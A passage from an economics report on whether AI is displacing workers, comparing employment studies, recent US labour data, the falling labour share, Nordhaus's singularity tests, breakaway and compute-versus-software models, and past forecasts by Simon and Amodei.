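| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall |
| Yale Budget Lab | Occupational mix, employment and unemployment | Occupations across the workforce | No clear link with AI |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Pay and hours | Danish workers who do and don't use chatbots | No effect above about 2% |
| McCrory | Unemployment | Workers in more and less exposed jobs | No relative rise |
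| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment | Recent graduates, older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant rise |
| Kaymak | Unemployment and job finding | More and less exposed occupations | Relative rise, through slower job finding |

Some of these results are compatible because the studies measure different things. If a graduate who would once have become a junior analyst takes a job in a hotel, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment does not rise. The payroll study would record that fall, but Fairlie and Wu would not.

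The disagreement between Kaymak and McCrory is harder to resolve, since both study unemployment. Kaymak rates occupations by what AI can do, whereas McCrory uses the tasks that people give to Claude. An occupation can rank high on one scale and low on the other, and neither scale captures differences like the one Furman describes between two White House offices that hire similar people. The choice of scale matters less for the payroll study, where employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10% to 13% under five alternative measures of exposure.

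The results also depend on whether firms stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Dismissals cost money, upset the remaining staff and lose people who know the work, but leaving a vacancy open costs little. If a fifth of a 100-person team leaves each year, it can shrink to 80 within a year without dismissals. The people who lose out are those who would have been hired, who were never on the payroll. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, November 2026) suggested that AI's effects may be appearing this way, as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment.

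Firms may cut hiring before they use AI. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) therefore tracks occupations' exposure to AI separately from firms' adoption of it. If many firms cut hiring in anticipation, studies of exposed occupations could find an effect years before studies of adopters do, and some of the lost hiring could come back if AI fell short of expectations.

A general hiring slowdown could produce a similar pattern without AI, because young people depend most on new openings. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them in their early twenties, when a slowdown would hurt them. But the payroll study finds a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. Dismissals may also be somewhat affected. Researchers who studied unemployment insurance claims in California found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

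### How a loss of entry-level jobs can disappear in the national figures

Suppose 10,000 people are working or looking for work, and 400 of them are unemployed. Of the 9,600 with jobs, 800 are aged 22 to 25, and half of those 800 are in exposed occupations. These proportions roughly match those in the ADP sample. Then entry-level jobs in exposed occupations fall by 15%, from 400 to 340.

| What happens to the 60 people | Unemployed | Working or looking for work | Unemployment rate |
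|---|---|---|---|
| They still have the jobs | 400 | 10,000 | 4.0% |
| All 60 are unemployed | 460 | 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 40 take other jobs, 10 return to study, 10 are unemployed | 410 | 9,990 | 4.1% |
| 45 take other jobs, 15 return to study | 400 | 9,985 | 4.0% |

If none of the 60 found anything else to do, people would notice the rise in unemployment. But if most of them took other work or went back to university, the unemployment rate would change by no more than it often does in a month. The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 would hardly show the loss either, because most of the 60 are under 25.

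Payroll records suggest that, among 22- to 25-year-olds, growth in other occupations made up for most of the decline in AI-exposed ones. The decline alone would have cut the age group's total employment by about 6%, but the total fell by only 1.9%. Over the same period, employment of workers aged 35 to 40 grew by 11%.

Savings from AI may help create the other jobs. Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that the firms most exposed to AI replace each dollar spent on labour with only three cents spent on AI. That leaves 97 cents to spend on something else, or to pass on to customers and owners. This is far from what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so technology", and the productivity effect could be large. The study measures substitution inside firms, so it can't show whether total demand for workers rose or fell.

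### The national figures for November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.03%, its lowest level since January 2025, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job was unchanged at 80.7%. This measure is useful because it excludes most students and pensioners and doesn't improve just because people stop looking for work.

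Economists read the report in opposite ways. In *A weakening labor market*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, Gould says that unemployment fell for the "wrong" reasons, because people left the labour force. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force has shrunk by a million in a year, by the published figures. Berger replies that the labour force has probably not shrunk at all. The decline appears only because the government adopted new population estimates in January without revising the earlier figures. In an experimental series that corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000.

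Even on Berger's figures, the labour force is growing slowly, so employers need to add few jobs to keep unemployment steady. They added an average of 47,000 a month over the past three months, which was enough to lower unemployment slightly. Weak job growth is therefore not in itself a sign that AI is replacing people.

The report's other details do not point to AI either. The largest losses were in leisure and hospitality (31,000), transport and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000), while manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, partly because of investment in AI. Real pay fell over the year, as hourly pay rose 3% and prices rose 3.7%, but many things besides automation can cause that.

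The typical unemployed person had been looking for work for 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years. The typical search looks longer because there are fewer short-term unemployed; Berger shows that the number of long-term unemployed has barely changed. Kaymak's finding that people take longer to find work rests on a comparison between occupations, which is better evidence than the national figure.

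### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The bank also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

Subtracting one figure from the other would not give AI's net effect on employment. The first is the total number of dismissals over three and a half years, and many of those people will have found other work. The second is the number of extra jobs at one time, and many of those jobs will end when construction finishes. The two groups of workers also aren't interchangeable, since a dismissed graphic designer in Chicago can't easily become an electrician on a site in Texas.

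The count of layoffs also depends on how companies explain them. A chief executive sounds more impressive crediting AI for job cuts than admitting to hiring too many people or losing customers. Critics call it "AI washing" when companies credit AI for cuts that had other causes. Companies can also leave AI out of their explanations. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs from October 2025 while investing heavily in AI, but said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. The count also misses firms that leave posts unfilled without announcing it, which is the most important change according to the payroll study.

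The absence of mass layoffs is equally hard to interpret. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects firms to continue hiring and firing little for another year. It also quotes sceptics who think bosses keep people on for reasons that have little to do with output. If they are right, AI could make many workers unnecessary well before firms dismiss them, and a recession might then bring the dismissals all at once.

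### Call centres and software developers

Call centres are among the clearest cases of an exposed occupation in decline. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

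The Philippines, where foreign companies send much of this work, shows no such decline. The country's industry association says contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, November 2026). The figure also covers firms that do other kinds of office work, so it may hide a fall in telephone jobs. Companies in rich countries may also still be moving calls to lower-paid workers abroad, in which case some of the jobs lost in rich countries went to people rather than machines.

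A fall of 5.3% in under three years is slightly less than 2% a year. That is faster than the long decline of American farm employment, but much slower than the loss of telephone operator jobs in a city that switched to dial. Many call-centre workers leave within a year or two, so firms could reduce their staff at this pace just by hiring less.

Software developers are at least as exposed, and Anthropic's engineers already have Claude write most of their code. But developers' share of American employment was reportedly still near its peak in August 2026. Customer demand may explain the difference. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies can use more of it, but few people call their bank more often because answering calls has become cheaper. Developers also decide what to build and check that it works, so their jobs are harder to split.

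The two occupations are more alike when we compare workers by age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has declined substantially for young workers in both software development and customer support. Employment of older workers in such occupations has stayed fairly stable or grown, according to the Stanford research institute SIEPR. Developers as a group can therefore keep their share of employment while fewer people enter the profession, which is consistent with Autor and Thompson's account of senior and junior engineers.

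Pay can mislead in the same way. After ChatGPT came out, average pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones. This could mean beginners were doing better, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the average would also rise if firms had mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

### What would count as displacement

To identify displacement, we would need to see employment fall relative to similar occupations with less AI in an occupation where AI use had risen, while output stayed the same or grew. An example would be a bank that answered as many calls as before with 20% fewer hours of human work, without sending calls abroad or making customers wait longer. This would count as displacement whether the bank had dismissed people or stopped replacing those who left.

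The payroll study has some of these features. Young people's employment has fallen most where users hand whole tasks to AI, and the gap has kept growing long after the pandemic boom reversed. But the study doesn't measure output, and the gap is smaller in the census survey and after adjusting for education. The evidence that AI is the cause would be much stronger if the gap also appeared in government records covering firms of all sizes, and if it spread to older workers as AI became able to do more of their work. Some government records already show a similar pattern by age and industry, though not by occupation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the payroll figures every month.

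If unemployment rose as much among builders and waiters as among programmers, a recession would be a better explanation than AI. A layoff announcement that mentions AI is evidence of displacement only if the work still gets done without the people who were laid off. Low unemployment does not rule out displacement, because displaced workers may have moved to worse jobs.

Even clear displacement in call centres or junior programming would not make human labour economically marginal as long as people could move into other work. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the less exposed occupations has grown by about 10% so far.

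## Which economy-wide measures would show labour losing importance

Employment can stay high while human work becomes much less important to the economy. In the earlier example of 100 people working alongside 1,000 AI systems, everyone still had work, but labour received only 2% of income. A low unemployment rate is therefore compatible with all four positions. Figures for income, output and investment would be more informative, although many other things affect them and some would change late.

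### The labour share and the self-employed

The labour share is the most direct measure. In a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, it also indicates how much a small change in hours worked affects output. If the share is 53%, a 1% cut in hours lowers output by about 0.53%. This holds only for small changes, because even with a low labour share, output could fall to zero if everyone stopped working.

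The labour share in US businesses outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau calculates the share by dividing what workers receive, including benefits, by the value of what these businesses produce. They account for about 76% of GDP. The measure leaves out government and non-profit organisations, which run many schools and hospitals, so it would miss much of the new work if people moved from offices into teaching and nursing.

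Self-employed people make the labour share hard to calculate. A plumber who owns a van and tools earns one income, part of it for working and part for owning the business. A common solution is to assume self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees. Suppose that, out of a total income of 100, employees earn 50, company owners 30 and the self-employed 20, and that the self-employed work a fifth as many hours as employees. This method counts 10 of the self-employed income as pay, so the labour share is 60%. Counting all 20 as pay would give 70%, and counting none would give 50%.

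AI could make it harder to separate labour income from capital income. If a consultant earned $500,000 a year by directing a team of AI agents, the method would count an ordinary wage as pay and the rest as income from capital, even though some of the rest might be a reward for the consultant's skill.

The labour share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that it was about 56.5% in 2017. It has therefore fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a year both before and after 2017. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT.

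Over the past year the labour share fell faster, by about 0.9 points. AI could be responsible, but so could a rise in profit margins. Profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose 17.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September release. That was the fastest increase since late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

Revisions make recent changes even harder to interpret. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026. The bureau later lowered it to 53.7%, according to Quartz (2026), and the latest index implies 54.0%. Revisions have also raised the second-quarter figure from 52.8% to about 53.4%. That increase is two-thirds as large as the share's fall over the past year, so it would take several years of data to establish that the decline had sped up.

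### How wages can rise as the labour share falls

The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If automation cuts the labour share by 5% but raises output per hour by 10%, the wage rises by 4.5%. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that if markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker. Automation that lowers the labour share raises wages while the share is above that level and lowers them once it is below.

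Korinek and Suh's model shows the same pattern. In the earlier example with three units of capital per worker, the wage peaks when labour receives 75% of income. With nine units, the wage peaks when labour's share is about 66%, because plentiful capital makes it worthwhile to automate more tasks.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve rich countries they study. In the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by about 2.4%. The American share fell by an average of 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, and they estimate that this fall accounted for 16% of real wage growth. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

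These results depend on the assumption that technology or investment caused the labour share to fall. Autor and Kausik accept that wages would fall if companies' market power were the cause, because a firm that charges more takes a larger share of income without producing more.

The size of the estimate is also doubtful because the formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which makes the result depend on the unit of measurement. The simplest case has an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a labour share of 60%. A 1% fall in the share then raises wages by about 2.2% if we write capital as 200 dollars per hour worked, but lowers them by about 2% if we write the same amount as 0.2 thousand dollars. The result should depend instead on how much capital it takes to replace an hour of human work, which Korinek and Suh also have to assume. The 16% figure is therefore much less secure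 than the general point that wages can rise while the labour share falls.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for whether computers are about to transform economic growth. He uses "singularity" for a point at which growth accelerates without limit and people "make no difference to economic performance". For practical purposes, he dates it to when growth passes 20% a year. The results below come from his January 2017 draft, whose data end around 2015.

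In his model, labour is fixed while computers and software improve by 10% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between them and labour is 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years and almost all income goes to capital. Yet by year 80 wages are growing by 200% a year, because machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, so cheap machines still make people more productive. The tests could therefore detect labour's declining share of income, but not whether wages will collapse.

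Nordhaus first tests whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on goods whose prices are falling fast, such as electronics. If they did, the fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy. In data on 89 categories of American spending from 1929 to 2012, the categories with the fastest price falls tended to lose a little of their share, which slowed growth in consumption by about 0.1% a year.

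His other six tests concern production. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of them every month and adds several of its own.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous; it is close to 1 | Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries |
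| Productivity growth accelerates | No; total factor productivity grew 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, well below its 1950s peak | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Still rising, to 47% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No; the ratio had been falling slowly | The Stanford lab has dropped this test |
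| Computers, software and similar assets make up more of the capital stock | Yes, but they would take over a century to dominate it | Software and research assets are still gaining; information equipment is back to its share of the early 2000s |
| Productivity speeds up outside the technology industry, a sign of gains that official figures miss | No | No regular estimates |

Nordhaus estimated that growth would pass 20% a year when capital received about 80% of income, which would happen around 2100 if capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000. Starting from today's share of 47%, the same pace gives a date in the late 2090s, so another decade of data has hardly changed his forecast. At the past year's faster pace, it would be the mid-2060s. But these straight-line projections can't predict a sudden change like the one in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, where wages collapse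 about three years after the start with no sign of it in the earlier figures.

The Stanford lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because automation could raise or lower it. A boom in data centres would raise it at first, but it would fall if machines later produced much more per dollar of capital. The last test matters because national accounts may miss improvements in free or fast-changing products. Nordhaus reasoned that if better computers were making other industries more productive, those industries' measured productivity should grow faster, and it had not.

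The published paper also tests whether capital goods are getting much cheaper and whether wage growth is accelerating. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, neither was happening. Slow wage growth counts against Nordhaus's version of the singularity, but not against Korinek and Suh's, in which wages fall.

On 1 July 2026 the Stanford lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and concluded that there was no decisive evidence. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab compares each indicator with a range of values that would be likely if its trend had stopped in 2010, so an indicator can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise as it did before then. The lab says both strong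 indicators are continuing their historical trends. They are consistent with a gradual transformation that began long before today's AI, but they don't show that AI has sped it up.

### Productivity and the gap between pay and output

Output per hour should rise sharply if machines take over work and do it well. In the example with three units of capital per worker, automating the first quarter of tasks raises output by 71% but lowers the labour share only from 100% to 96%. Productivity could therefore provide an earlier warning than the labour share. But productivity barely changes when workers lose tasks to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies".

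American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, but this only matches the average since 1947. Quarterly figures are too erratic to help much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated second-quarter annualised growth at 1.4%, then revised it to 2.1%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If productivity here means output per worker, these forecasts imply that firms would need about 0.6% fewer workers.

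Comparing pay with output per hour shows whether workers share in the gains. Between 2022 and 2025, output per hour rose 7.7% and real hourly pay rose 3.7%. In the latest year, output per hour rose 2.1% and real hourly pay rose 1.0%.

Part of a gap between pay and output growth can come from prices, as in the dispute between Allen and Crafts over the Industrial Revolution, because statisticians adjust pay for consumer prices but output for business prices. The latest figures imply that business prices rose about 4.0% over the year and consumer prices about 3.5%. This difference made the gap between pay and output growth 1.1 points, smaller than the 1.6% fall in the labour share.

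### Investment, interest rates and AI revenue

Firms must buy computers before AI can replace workers, so investment should rise before productivity or the labour share changes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites a figure of about $286 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025, which is roughly 1% of GDP. It also cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025.

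These figures reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Information equipment last made up this large a share of business equipment in the early 2000s, after an internet boom that did not lead to explosive growth. AI's contribution to GDP is also hard to isolate, because the national accounts can't cleanly separate AI from other information technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that technology industries contributed more to growth in the first half of 2025 than investment figures alone suggest, but their contribution probably overstates AI's.

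Real interest rates could also rise early. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Productive machines would also raise the return on capital, which roughly triples in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. The Stanford lab considers current interest rates mild evidence, since they are high but within their historical range. Government borrowing or concern about inflation could raise them too.

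A more revealing measure is the network-adjusted capital share, the fraction of spending on a product that goes to capital owners across the whole supply chain. Suppose a server sells for $1,000, and its maker spends $200 on wages and $500 on chips, leaving $300 for the owners. The chipmaker spends $150 of its $500 on wages and keeps $350. Capital then receives $650 of the $1,000, or 65%. If the share for computers and robots reached 100%, machines could make more machines without any human work. In electronics the share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak earlier this century. This is fairly good evidence that machines are not close to reproducing themselves.

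*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI research, the share of research spending that goes on compute instead of salaries and other costs. This share should rise as AI takes over researchers' work, but it would also rise if researchers ran larger experiments.

AI revenue relative to GDP shows how much customers are paying for AI now. There is no official statistic for it, and adding up companies' sales would count some of the same money more than once. If an app company takes $100 from customers and pays an AI developer $60, and the developer pays a data centre $45, their combined revenue is $205, but customers spent only $100.

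AI revenue could also stay small while AI replaced a lot of work. Stevens found that the firms most exposed to AI spend three cents on it for every dollar of labour they replace. Pay is roughly half of GDP, so if AI took over a tenth of all paid work at that price, its revenue would be about 0.15% of GDP. Although high revenue would show that AI had become important, we could not conclude from low revenue that labour was safe.

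### When machines can pay for more machines

Workers provide savings as well as work. If automation cuts their pay, it may also reduce the money available for more automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without those savings. They call this point "breakaway" and define it by a surplus:

B = s_K × Y_K + s_M × Y_M − I

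Here Y_K is the income from ordinary capital, Y_M is the income from "artificial labour" (AI and robots that do people's work), and s_K and s_M are the fractions of these incomes that the owners save. I is the investment needed to maintain the machines and keep automating at a given pace. The economy reaches breakaway when B is zero or more.

Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 50 and owners receive 30 from ordinary capital and 20 from artificial labour. Owners save 40% of their income and workers save 10% of theirs. Continued automation costs 22, so owners, who save 20, need 2 of the 5 that workers save. If artificial labour's income rises to 30 and wages fall to 40, owners save 24 and can fund automation without workers' savings.

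Output did not grow in this example and could have fallen. If it dropped to 95, with 28.5 going to ordinary capital and 30 to artificial labour, owners would still save 23.4. Edhan and Hellman prove that automation can strengthen breakaway while lowering output, as long as it shifts enough income to the owners of machines. Staying beyond breakaway is harder if each further step in automation costs more than the last, because savings have to keep up with the cost.

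Breakaway and the economic irrelevance of labour can occur separately. An economy could finance its machines without workers' savings while people still did essential tasks, or automate almost everything and still rely on workers' savings. Wages could also rise or fall. In the model, adding artificial labour lowers workers' total income only if people and machines are close enough substitutes, which requires an elasticity of substitution above 3 if ordinary capital receives a third of income.

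Edhan and Hellman's condition is theoretical. Current national accounts don't separate AI's income from other income, so they could not show how close the United States is to meeting the condition. Whether AI companies pay for data centres from their own profits would be a rough sign at best, because outside investors' money may also come from profits instead of wages.

### Why average pay is a poor alarm

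Edhan and Hellman also show that average pay in the surviving jobs can rise while most jobs disappear. They assume a job needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do a fraction β of all tasks, and each job has n core tasks drawn at random, the share of jobs that still need a person is 1 − βⁿ. With ten core tasks per job, 99.9% of jobs still need a person when machines can do half of all tasks. Most jobs disappear in a short period near the end, when machines can do nearly all tasks.

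Near full automation, total pay and the number of jobs shrink at about the same rate, so losing tasks barely changes average pay per job. Anything that makes the remaining workers more productive raises that average. The table assumes that better AI and more equipment double the pay for each remaining human task from one row to the next.

| Tasks machines can do | Jobs that still need a person | Total pay | Average pay in those jobs |
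|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6% | 20 | 136 |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 4 | 262 |

Someone who looked only at average pay would think workers were doing very well, even though total pay had fallen by 96%. Real jobs would not disappear this neatly, because machines' strengths are not random. But average pay can also mislead much earlier, for example when firms stop hiring their lowest-paid beginners.

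Measuring total real pay per adult, rather than per worker, would avoid this problem. In American business, real hourly pay rose 1.0% and hours worked rose 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so total real pay grew about 1.2%, while output grew 2.3%. Workers as a group were still gaining, but less than owners were.

### What each position predicts

The labour share falls towards zero in both Korinek and Suh's wage collapse and Restrepo's economy, so it cannot distinguish them. Total real pay collapses only in the first, so it could tell them apart, but not until machines had taken over much of the work. A stable labour share would favour the other two positions for now. It would give little evidence about the distant future, because Jones and Tonetti's three paths look the same for 75 years.

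The predictions below apply while AI is taking over a growing share of tasks. A dash means the position implies no clear prediction.

| Measure | Wages collapse | Wages last, but labour's share vanishes | Hard tasks keep labour scarce | New work and human preference | Latest US reading | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, ages 25–54 | Can stay high | Can stay high | High | High | 80.7% | Lags |
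| Labour share | Falls steeply | Falls towards zero | Changes slowly for decades | Steady if enough new work appears | 53.0%, a record low | Lags |
| Growth in output per hour | Speeds up sharply | Speeds up with compute | Speeds up slowly | – | 2.1% over the year | Leads the labour share if machines are very productive |
| Total real pay | Rises, then collapses | Holds up or rises | Rises | Rises | Up about 1.2% over the year | Lags |
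| Average real hourly pay | Can rise until late | Holds up or rises | Rises | Rises, but unevenly | Up 1.0% over the year | Lags |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% | Stays well below 100% | – | Flat or slightly down | Leads |
| AI investment relative to GDP | Rises fast | Rises fast | Rises slowly | – | About 1% in 2025 | Leads |
| AI revenue relative to GDP | Becomes large | Becomes very large | Stays modest as prices fall | – | No official figure | Moves with use, but can understate it |
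| Real interest rates | Rise sharply | Rise if growth speeds up | Change little at first | – | High, but within their historical range | Lead |
| Breakaway surplus | Turns positive | Turns positive | – | – | Not measured | Could lead or lag |

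## How fast the change could come, and how past forecasts did

If wages fell over fifty years, most people could retire or choose another career, as farmers' children did, but if the fall took only five, most workers would have no time to adjust. The speed depends on what holds automation back once AI seems able to do a task.

### Scarce compute or missing software

Restrepo considers two extreme cases. In the first, developers know how to automate a task but compute is scarce, so firms automate it only once the economy has enough compute to make that worthwhile. In the second, compute is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, and firms automate the task as soon as someone works out how.

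The earlier example, in which 100 units of compute can replace a worker, shows the difference. The table compares two cases, one where the software exists from the start and one where it arrives when the economy has 10,000 units of compute.

| Units of compute | Price of a unit, software known from the start | Wage | Price of a unit, software arrives late | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
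| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.025 | 10 |
| 10,000, just before the software arrives | 0.05 | 5 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 10,000, just after | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |

In the economy where the software is known from the start, the wage climbs to 5 and stays there. If the software arrives late, the wage first climbs to 50, because nothing else can do the worker's task, and then drops by 90% at once to the same level of 5.

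Most people can do more than one task. Suppose paralegals file documents, review contracts and prepare witnesses, and each task takes more compute to automate than the one before. If compute is what limits automation, firms automate filing first. For a while people and machines both file, so a paralegal earns what it costs to run the compute that does the same work, and pay falls as compute gets cheaper. Once all the paralegals have moved to other tasks, their pay can rise again. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

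If software limits automation, machines take over tasks in whatever order researchers solve them. Automating contract review could raise or lower paralegals' pay, depending on how much that saves, but automating their last task always lowers it, because they have no other task to move to and lose the premium for work only they could do. Total wages can also jump in either direction.

Restrepo gets these results by assuming that every task is a bottleneck and that more compute in one part of the economy makes workers elsewhere more valuable. He thinks that in reality compute could be the limit at some times and software at others.

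### How to tell which limit applies

The rent on a given chip is one clue to whether compute or software is the limit. If compute is the limit, the rent should fall steadily as firms build more chips. If software is the limit, the rent can jump when a new program lets the chips do more valuable work, as in the table, where it rises tenfold. The price of an AI model's answers is less useful, because more efficient software lowers that price even when chips are scarce.

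The amount a firm saves when it switches from workers to AI can also indicate whether compute was holding it back. If compute were the limit, firms would switch as soon as AI cost no more than the worker, and at first they would save almost nothing. Stevens finds that the most exposed firms spend three cents on AI for every dollar of labour they replace, which suggests that compute was not holding those firms back. This evidence is only suggestive, because AI companies may be charging less than their full costs.

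Unused capacity would also help show whether software or compute is the limit. If chips sat idle in data centres while people still did well-paid office work, that would suggest that AI software could not yet do the work. Queues and usage limits would suggest that compute was scarce. The tripling of AI compute in 2025 suggests that buyers expected to use it, but firms also buy chips for future demand and use many of them to train models rather than to serve customers.

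Neither of Restrepo's cases accounts for how slowly organisations can adopt new technology. In his second case, firms adopt new software immediately, but AT&T took most of a century to replace its telephone operators. If firms still pay people to do a task that AI can already do cheaply, the limit may be slow adoption rather than chips or software.

### How far AI has spread

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Workers report more use than firms do. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. Both surveys can be right, because large firms employ many people and some workers use AI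 even though their employer hasn't adopted it.

AI has had less effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

Earlier technologies also took a long time to affect productivity. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share reached half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade. At first, factory owners had replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the factory to suit the work.

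Computers followed a similar course. The first commercial microprocessor went on sale in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995.

ChatGPT came out only four years ago. If AI took half as long as the microprocessor did, its effect would appear around 2034, so small effects today are weak evidence that later ones will be small. AI could be quicker because it runs on computers that firms already own, but firms still have to reorganise their work around it. AI that could reorganise a firm by itself would shorten the delay, but it would have to be much more capable than the models that failed Epoch AI's tests.

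### Simon's forecast and Amodei's

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics and the Turing Award in computing, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do", as Chicago Booth Review recounts. More than forty years after that 1985 deadline, machines still can't do most physical jobs unsupervised.

In his best-known forecast, Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to Lichtenberg. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, after the one-year mark had passed, but the forecast runs until May 2030.

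For unemployment to reach even 10% by then, about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work, or roughly 240,000 more every month from now on. That is almost fifty times the number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI each month. Unemployment has risen that fast before, from 5% to 10% between the end of 2007 and October 2009, but that was during a financial crisis.

The part of the forecast about entry-level jobs has held up better. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports a 19% employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations, up four percentage points in eleven months. At that pace the gap would reach about 36% by May 2030, a large loss but still less than half. This calculation favours Amodei's forecast because it treats the whole gap as lost jobs, when about half of the current gap comes from growth in other occupations.

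In the extreme scenario from Korinek and his co-authors, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, but the economy is also growing by 15% a year and the labour share has dropped from 60% to 45%. In their modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. If Amodei's forecast comes true because AI has taken over the work, output should be growing much faster than it is now.

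Amodei has also changed his emphasis more than once. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he made his more hopeful remark about everyone doing the last 10% of the job. In June he said that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. He said what "could" happen and gave no probability, so reaching 2030 without major job losses would not strictly prove him wrong.

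### Who has been too slow and who too fast

Recently, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Some of the predictions come from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events.

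| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
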